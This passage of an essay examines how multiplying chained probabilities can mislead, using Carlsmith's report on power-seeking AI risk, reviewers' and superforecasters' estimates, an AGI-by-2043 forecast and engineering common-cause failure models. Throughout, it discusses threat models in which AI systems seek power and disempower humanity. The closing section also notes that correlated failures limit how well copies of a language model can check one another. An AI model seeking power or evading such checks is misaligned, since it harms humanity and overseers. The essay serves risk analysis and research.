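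Carlsmith describes his disagreement with Soares as mainly substantive. He gives more weight than Soares to optimistic possibilities on many questions, including the difficulty of alignment, the speed of AI progress and society's ability to correct mistakes. He therefore seriously doubts several premises to which Soares gives more than 90 percent, and together these doubts lower his overall estimate.

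Later events bear most directly on the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. One critic said Carlsmith had given only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents, but then accepted the correction that the premise requires strong incentives and defines the systems more narrowly. In the same discussion, one commenter said that companies were already clearly trying to build such systems and offered to bet on it. Another still gave the premise only 90 to 95 percent, since a different kind of AI might be more competitive by the time APS systems are possible. Even if the second premise were certain, Carlsmith's product would rise only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

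### Disagreement among the reviewers

Twelve people reviewed the report, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. Nine of them gave a number for all six premises. Adding the six numbers that Soares chose quickly makes ten sets:

| Premise | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 25% | 64.2% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 70.5% | 100% |
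| 3. Alignment hard | 0.1% | 56.0% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 10% | 61.3% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5% | 57.5% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 50% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Product of each person's six numbers | 0.00002% | 17.0% | 69% |

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, assigning 0.1 percent to the third premise and 0.5 percent to the fifth. If he hedged these probabilities toward one half, his answer is too high. His reasons for the low probabilities are about AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that agents with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that its leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish the version that the case for catastrophe needs.

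At the other end, Daniel Kokotajlo gave six numbers that multiply to 44 percent but put the overall risk at 65 percent. He had raised concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have adjusted the total for it. If that explains the whole difference, he increased his product by a factor of only 1.5 despite taking the fallacy seriously.

Reviewers who gave a high number to one premise tended to give high numbers to others. The six premises form 15 pairs, and the correlation across the ten reviewers is positive in 13 of them. The strongest correlation is 0.93, between the difficulty of alignment and disempowerment, and the next is 0.69, between strong incentives and trillion-dollar damage. Shared assumptions like those described earlier, about sudden change or the power of incentives, might explain both.

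The statistical evidence for a general pattern is weak. All 15 correlations come from the same ten people, and one person with low numbers nearly throughout can make many of them positive at once. They therefore can't be treated as 15 separate coin flips, which would give at least 13 positives only 0.4 percent of the time. Only three of the 15 are individually significant at the usual 5 percent level, before correcting for running 15 tests.

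### Why correlation between people is not dependence between events

These correlations don't show that the premises themselves depend on one another, though some people read them that way. Suppose two people each judge two tosses of a biased coin. One is sure it lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the other is sure it does so 40 percent of the time. Their numbers for the two tosses are perfectly correlated, but each person regards the tosses as independent and is right to multiply. Conversely, if all the reviewers gave identical numbers, there would be no correlation between people to measure, but the events could still be closely linked.

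The disagreement does make the steps dependent for a third person who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.4, and she thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right. If the first is right, the chance that all six steps happen is 0.9⁶, or 53.1 percent. If the second is right, it is 0.4⁶, or 0.4 percent. The average is 27 percent. If she instead averages the reviewers' numbers for each step and then multiplies, she gets 0.65⁶, or only 7.5 percent.

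Which reviewer is right affects the probability of every step, as the state of the harvest does in the trailer example, and using 0.65 every time ignores this. For two steps, the average of the reviewers' products exceeds the product of the average numbers for each step by the covariance between the reviewers' numbers for the two steps. A positive correlation between those numbers therefore affects how a reader should combine the estimates, but it doesn't show that any one reviewer made a mistake.

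In the reviewers' data, averaging the ten people's probabilities for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 7.6 percent. Multiplying each person's probabilities first and then averaging the ten results gives 17.0 percent, more than twice as high. The higher figure depends heavily on who took part, because the three highest results make up 84 percent of the total. Without Soares, the two figures fall to 5.6 and 11.2 percent.

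Averaging the products also treats each reviewer's six numbers as either all right or all wrong. A reader might instead think that one reviewer is right about the technology and another about politics. If she thinks the reviewers' errors on different premises are completely unrelated, multiplying the averages is correct. If she is unsure, her answer will probably lie between the two figures.

A later survey shows a similar gap. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises, and by May 2023 their median estimates were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent. These multiply to 0.2 percent, but the forecasters' median estimate for the whole chain was 1 percent. The gap could exist even if every forecaster multiplied correctly, because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians.

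Hedging toward one half can't explain why the superforecasters' product was so much lower than Carlsmith's. They were more confident than he was about the first three premises and much less confident about the last three, all of which they put below one half. As an illustration, extremizing their medians by √3 lowers the product from 0.2 percent to about 0.015 percent. They also disagreed sharply with him on the largely moral question of whether losing power to AI systems would be a catastrophe, putting the probability at 40 percent where he put it at 95.

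### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

The longest chain in this debate concerns when advanced AI will arrive rather than whether it will be dangerous. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). They use a definition from an Open Philanthropy contest, which is roughly AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour and call AI within it "transformative", to distinguish it from AI that is as intelligent as a person but too expensive to use widely.

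They multiply ten conditional probabilities. The last column shows one way of raising the answer to 10 percent, which is to multiply the odds of every event by about 3.3 (arithmetic for illustration):

| Event by 2043 | Their probability | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 83% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 69% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 39% |
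| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 83% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 74% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 89% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 97% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 89% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 97% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 10% |

Ten events at 58 percent each would give the 0.4 percent estimate, while 10 percent requires an average of 79 percent. To raise every factor by the same proportion, each would have to be multiplied by 1.38, which is impossible for the events already at 90 or 95 percent. The change in the last column is substantial and therefore has to be uneven. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that reaching 10 percent takes unreasonably high numbers, and that even 3 percent is unlikely. The contest's judges had put the probability between about 10 and 45 percent.

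Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to produce a low answer. They ask whether they have overlooked parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities, and think they have done neither. They defend the method as a way to correct intuition, which may underestimate how much many requirements together lower a probability. That fits the experiments in which people overestimated the probability of conjunctions.

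In their account, conditioning on progress toward AGI raises some probabilities and lowers others. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. But they also think AGI would make war and regulation more likely, because other countries would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. Suppose the chance of avoiding each of these would be 90 percent without AGI (an invented figure) instead of 70. Using those unconditional numbers would have raised their answer from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

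Hedging toward one half is not what makes the estimate low either. Extremizing all ten numbers by √3 cuts the answer to 0.2 percent. Three of the events lie below one half, and these multiply to 2.9 percent, which is therefore the most that correcting this kind of hedging could give. If the numbers were all unconditional, the limit would be 16 percent, the probability of the least likely event. (These and the remaining calculations are again only illustrative.)

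An error is more likely in two places where the events overlap. The computing power that AGI needs affects both its running costs and the number of chips the world must make. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only an 80 percent chance that this requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the human brain's. If AGI turns out to be cheap to run, one likely reason is that it needs little computing power, and then it probably also needs fewer chips. They rank the requirement as their greatest uncertainty about chip production, so their 46 percent chance of enough chips and power may be too low once low running costs are assumed. But even raising it to 100 percent would only increase the final answer to 0.9 percent.

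The second overlap involves the derailments. If the world has already built the algorithms, robots and chip factories by 2043, no war or regulation can have stopped it. The risk of such a war should then already be part of the 46 percent for chips. If the 46 percent is instead conditional on nothing interfering, the probability of avoiding war shouldn't be conditional on AGI arriving. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a different order might make more sense in places, such as for chip production and the derailments. Removing all five derailments, the most this objection could justify, raises the answer to 1.1 percent.

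A commenter on LessWrong argues more broadly that a model with six or more stages almost certainly gives an answer that is far too low, and names this essay as an example. He supposes that a skilled estimator has a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first step, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the next five, because conditioning on the earlier steps gets harder. Multiplying these gives an 8 percent chance of underestimating none of the steps. But his argument also multiplies six guesses, and it treats one underestimated step as enough to make the whole answer far too low. A small underestimate has little effect, and an overestimate elsewhere can cancel it.

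Events since 2023 have settled none of the ten steps. AI progress bears most on the first two, algorithms and learning, and if both were now certain, the product would be 1.7 percent. The five derailments can't be ruled out until 2043, and a few years without one are only weak evidence that none will happen. If the risk were spread evenly over twenty years and the first three had passed safely, the chance of avoiding all five would rise from 38 to 44 percent. Together, the two changes would raise the product to only 1.9 percent.

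Whether 0.4 percent is far too low depends mostly on the estimates for running costs, robots and chip production. Those estimates are 16, 60 and 46 percent, which multiply to 4.4 percent, so the total would stay below 5 percent even if the other seven events were certain. Critics who think the right answer is 10 percent or more therefore have to show that at least one of these three estimates is too low. The 16 percent for running costs could rise the most, but nobody can measure what transformative AGI costs to run until someone has built it.

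## Ways to check and correct a chained estimate

An outsider can't tell from a list of stated probabilities whether the person who wrote them hedged or conditioned too little. The estimator herself can do better, because she can put the same question to herself in a different form and see whether her answers agree. Agreement doesn't prove that an estimate is right, but a contradiction proves that at least one of her numbers is wrong. (All calculations with invented figures below are arithmetic for illustration.)

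### Estimating a step whole and in parts

Suppose the organiser of the village fête thinks she has an 80 percent chance of getting a council licence in time. The next day she splits this step in two. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the committee will approve the fête and, if it does, an 85 percent chance that the paperwork will arrive in time. These multiply to 68 percent. The chain rule requires this figure to equal her original 80 percent, so her estimates are inconsistent.

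This test can detect hedging and insufficient conditioning, since both make the product of the parts too low compared with the whole. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong. People tend to overestimate a conjunction when they judge it directly, as they did in the marble experiments, so the 80 percent for the licence could be the wrong one.

You can sometimes use the numbers to narrow down the explanation. The organiser gave the licence and the committee's approval the same probability. If she hedges everything by the same linear or log-odds rule, their correct probabilities must also be equal, which would mean the paperwork is never late. If she knows it is sometimes late, this kind of hedging can't be her only mistake.

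A forecaster should write down her estimate for the whole step before she thinks about its parts. She should then wait until she has half forgotten that number before estimating the parts, or ask someone else with the same evidence to estimate them. Otherwise she will probably choose probabilities for the parts that multiply to the number she remembers. Carlsmith's comparison of his three-premise and six-premise arguments was a weak check for this reason.

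The test also works in reverse, by merging steps. Carlsmith gives his fourth premise, trillion-dollar damage, a probability of 65 percent and his fifth, the disempowerment of humanity, 40 percent. Multiplied together, these give 26 percent. Someone who finds both numbers reasonable can estimate the probability of disempowerment directly, given the first three premises, and compare it with 26 percent.

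In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that as the earlier stages succeed, the later conditional probabilities should become so extreme that dividing the claim further could not lower the total. An estimator can't try every possible division, but she can try two or three on the steps she is least sure about.

A gap between the two answers can also be legitimate. If the organiser's question had been whether the council would let the fête go ahead, the true chance might have been higher than the product of the steps, because officials might allow it despite late paperwork. The gap would then have revealed a route she had overlooked, not an error. Passing the test also proves little. Someone who gives a step 49 percent and each of its halves 70 percent is consistent, but all three numbers could be far too low.

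### Estimating the chain in each possible world

If the estimator suspects that one unknown fact affects several steps, she can estimate the whole chain once as if the fact were true and once as if it were false, then average the two answers, weighting each by the probability of its case. The trailer example used this method, with an early harvest and a late harvest as the two cases. The method corrects for a common cause that the step-by-step estimates missed. It may also make conditioning easier, because she has to imagine one fact instead of a string of successes.

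Carlsmith's advice to turn a shared driver into a premise comes to the same thing, as long as the estimator also counts the cases in which the driver is absent. Suppose a driver is 30 percent likely to be present, and each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success with it and a 40 percent chance without it. The chain's probability is:

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ = 17.7 percent + 0.7 percent = 18.4 percent

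Each of the five steps has an unconditional probability of 55 percent, and multiplying them gives only 5.0 percent. If the estimator adds the driver as a sixth step and ignores the case where the driver is absent, she gets 17.7 percent, which is only slightly too low. But if each step had a 70 percent chance without the driver, that case would contribute 11.8 percentage points, and leaving it out would lose two-fifths of the total.

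A driver can also be the person who describes the chain. Carlsmith gives the example of a chief executive with a very specific plan for making a company succeed. The steps are linked, because an executive who can carry out one of them can probably carry out the others. Carlsmith also sketches a two-step version of the argument about AI, in which one estimates how likely artificial general intelligence is by 2070, and then how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about the danger.

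The estimate can depend mostly on this second question. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to a view on which catastrophe is 90 percent likely, and thinks catastrophe is 5 percent likely if that view is wrong. Her total is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5 percent, and two-thirds of it comes from a view she thinks is probably wrong. If she gave that view a 20 percent chance instead, her total would be 22 percent. The method includes the common cause correctly, but she still has to decide how much to trust the view.

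For each step, the weighted average of the probabilities in the separate worlds should match the estimator's belief about that step on its own. In the example with the driver, the average is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, so someone who firmly believes that the step has a 70 percent chance has to revise either that belief or the numbers in the calculation. The estimator should also avoid counting the same dependence twice. Once she has assumed that the driver is present, early successes are no longer evidence for it, so she shouldn't raise the probabilities of later steps because of them.

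The choice of worlds can mislead. If the two worlds in the trailer example gave each step a 70 and 30 percent chance instead of 90 and 10, the answer would fall from 26.6 to 5.9 percent, although each step would still average 50 percent. An estimator can therefore raise her answer several times over by imagining two very different worlds, much as a sceptic can lower it by listing more stages.

### Splitting survival as well as catastrophe

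Hedging lowers the estimated probability of an outcome that needs many things to happen, but raises it for an outcome that can happen in many ways. If an outcome can happen by any of six independent routes and an estimator gives each route a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 63/64. With three routes, it is 7/8.

The effect is worse when the routes are unlikely. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a probability of 1 percent, their total probability is 10 percent. Log-odds shrinkage with c = 1/√3 raises each route to 6.6 percent and the total to 66 percent.

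Rewriting a list of requirements for catastrophe as a list of ways to survive doesn't check the estimate, because it is the same calculation with the answer subtracted from 1. If catastrophe needs six things and each has a probability of 50 percent, its probability is 1/64, and the chance that at least one of the six fails to happen is 63/64. Carlsmith's report includes a version rewritten like this, but Soares is not reassured that its 5 percent chance of catastrophe becomes a 95 percent chance of survival.

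Carlsmith replied that the rewritten version had a different purpose. Some people give low probabilities to any claim they are shown because they think scepticism is a virtue. Rewording can expose this habit, because their probabilities for a claim and its denial will add up to less than 100 percent. It can't expose hedging toward 50 percent, which lowers the probability of the more likely answer by as much as it raises that of the other, so the two still add up to 100 percent.

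Soares instead wants *survival* described as a series of things that must all happen. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and work on it competently. He imagines someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain and gives these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He adds that these aren't his own numbers.

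One way to check a chained estimate is to estimate the opposite outcome by the same method, since the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Someone who accepted both a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 22.5 percent chance of survival would leave 72.5 percent unaccounted for. Either some of the probabilities are too low or the lists of steps leave out other ways of reaching each outcome.

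Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three conditions, for instance even if advanced AI arrives within 20 years. The 22.5 percent is then a lower bound on the probability of survival, just as his own 5 percent is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Together, the two lists imply only that the probability of catastrophe is between 5 and 77.5 percent.

He says that the argument depends on how necessary the three conditions are, but he isn't sure what a probability of "needing" them would mean. We can avoid this difficulty by asking for x, the chance of survival if at least one condition fails:

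chance of survival = 0.225 + 0.775x

If x is 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. For catastrophe to be only 5 percent likely, x has to be about 94 percent, which would mean failing to meet the conditions hardly matters. Someone who finds that implausible has to raise the 5 percent or give the conditions higher probabilities. The check doesn't show which of these to do, and it can make survival look too unlikely if the estimator treats helpful conditions as necessary ones.

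One reviewer of Carlsmith's report argues that its question leads readers to give low answers. A reader who works through the steps to disaster may picture one dangerous AI system, or one generation of them, and ask what could go wrong. Lasting safety requires much more, because every developer who could build such a system has to avoid disaster until something stops new developers from trying. If 20 developers each had an independent 97 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be only 54 percent.

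But that 54 percent is also a chained product, and ignoring dependence could make it too low. Developers copy one another's methods, so if one developer's safety measures work, the others' are more likely to work too. The chance that all 20 avoid disaster could be as high as 97 percent. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters, but he thought estimating the chance of a good future would raise too many questions outside the scope of his report, such as whether people would misuse AI systems that follow instructions.

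### Correcting each step for hedging

Extremizing assumes that the estimator has hedged, without checking whether she has. If she hasn't, it makes her numbers worse, as may have happened with GPT-5.1's forecasts. It also doesn't correct for dependence between the steps, so someone who extremizes unconditional probabilities may get closer to the right product, but only by luck.

The multiplier for the log-odds therefore has to come from a track record. Suppose a forecaster has said 80 percent on 50 occasions and the event happened on 45 of them, which is 90 percent of the time. The log-odds of 80 percent are 1.386 and those of 90 percent are 2.197, so the record suggests a multiplier of about 1.6. Six steps, each estimated at 80 percent, multiply to 26 percent before the correction and 53 percent after it.

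Fifty forecasts are a small sample, though. If they are independent, the usual 95 percent margin of error puts the true success rate anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. A rate of 79 percent would require almost no correction, while 96 percent would require a multiplier of about 2.2. The corrected product for the six-step chain could therefore be anything from 24 to 77 percent, because multiplying the steps magnifies an error in the correction just as it magnifies the original hedging.

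The past questions also need to resemble the new ones. Someone's record of forecasting elections a few months ahead is weak evidence of how she hedges when she has to imagine the fifth stage of an unprecedented event. Averaged forecasts also tend to be too cautious, so a multiplier based on them would be too large for one person's numbers.

Without a record of past estimates, anyone can choose a multiplier that gives the answer they want. Six steps at 70 percent multiply to 11.8 percent. Multiplying each step's log-odds by 2.5 raises the product to about 50 percent, and multiplying them by 4.8 raises it to about 90 percent. If every step is above one half, a large enough multiplier can raise the product to any higher value short of certainty.

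Soares expected his own conditional probabilities to rise as he thought more about the multiple-stage fallacy. He may be right, but readers can't tell whether such a rise would correct for hedging or reflect growing confidence in his view of AI. He also argues that Carlsmith's way of splitting up survival would require considerable skill at extremizing conditional probabilities (moving them closer to 0 or 1), which he doesn't see in Carlsmith's report. Nobody has published a track record that would show whether either of them has this skill.

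An estimator who does extremize should set the multiplier before she sees the product. She should apply it to every step, including those below one half, and to any competing list of requirements for survival. She should also publish the uncorrected numbers so that readers can undo the adjustment.

### How engineers handle common-cause failures

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and chemical works have the same problem with dependence. A plant may have two backup pumps so that one can take over if the other fails. If each pump fails 1 in 100 times when needed, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But a flood, a bad batch of parts or a mistake by the maintenance crew could disable both at once.

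According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 (2010) suggests the *beta-factor model* for estimating how much common causes add to the chance that a safety system fails when needed. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components together, and the rest are independent. If each of n components has a small probability Q of failing, then approximately:

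chance that all n fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every component fails separately. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the results are:

| Pumps | If failures are independent | Beta-factor model | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | about 1,000 |

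The third pump adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. For two components that rarely fail, β is also close to the correlation between their failures, which is 0.099 here. The model therefore fits the two-step formula given earlier, but it uses the share of failures that hit every component at once, which engineers can estimate from maintenance records.

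With three or more pumps, the model overstates the chance of losing them all if a shared cause can disable some without disabling all. Assessments of commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed versions, the alpha-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models, which have separate parameters for failures of different numbers of components. Engineers estimate these parameters from records of past failures and update them periodically. Without such records, an estimator has to guess β, and in the table the chance of losing two or three pumps is almost proportional to β.

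Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply this branch of engineering to general-purpose AI systems. They still use the chain rule: in their example, the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that an AI system has some capability, times the probability that someone misuses that capability if it exists, times the probability of harm given that misuse. They also tell assessors to consider how one step might affect the likelihood of later ones.

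Wisakanto and colleagues don't carry over a numerical factor like β in their instructions for combining steps. Their list of ways risks can spread includes correlation, which they describe as harm that emerges when many users or copies of a system make linked decisions. Assessors have the option of using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with a conditional probability for each link. Wisakanto and colleagues write that the field still needs methods for identifying and modelling correlated failures across several AI systems.

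Their main protection against low answers is more general. Assessors on a team make separate estimates, compare their reasons, and then keep the highest well-justified estimate. This doesn't require knowing why an estimate is low, but it can easily overcorrect. If five assessors are each equally likely to be above or below the correct value, and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is too high 31 times out of 32. Discussing the estimates before choosing one might reduce the excess.

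The framework's probability scale also hides small errors. Each band covers a factor of ten, and the top one runs from 10 to 100 percent. Six steps at 95 percent each multiply to 74 percent, and six steps at 80 percent multiply to 26 percent. Both results fall in the top band, so this much hedging wouldn't change the reported result. Six steps at 50 percent multiply to 1.6 percent, which is one band lower.

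An assessment that considers several routes to disaster can still understate the total risk if it doesn't combine their probabilities. When an assessment includes several scenarios for one group of system features, Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among them instead of adding their probabilities. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 2 percent chance of disaster would together have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one, but the highest single figure is 2 percent.

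A number like β would be most useful where many copies of one AI system do the same job or check one another's work. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, failures of two copies of the same language model had a correlation of 0.92. This result comes from one kind of task, and the failures were too common for the approximate formula to apply. But if rare and dangerous failures were even half as strongly correlated, a second copy would catch only about half of the first one's mistakes.
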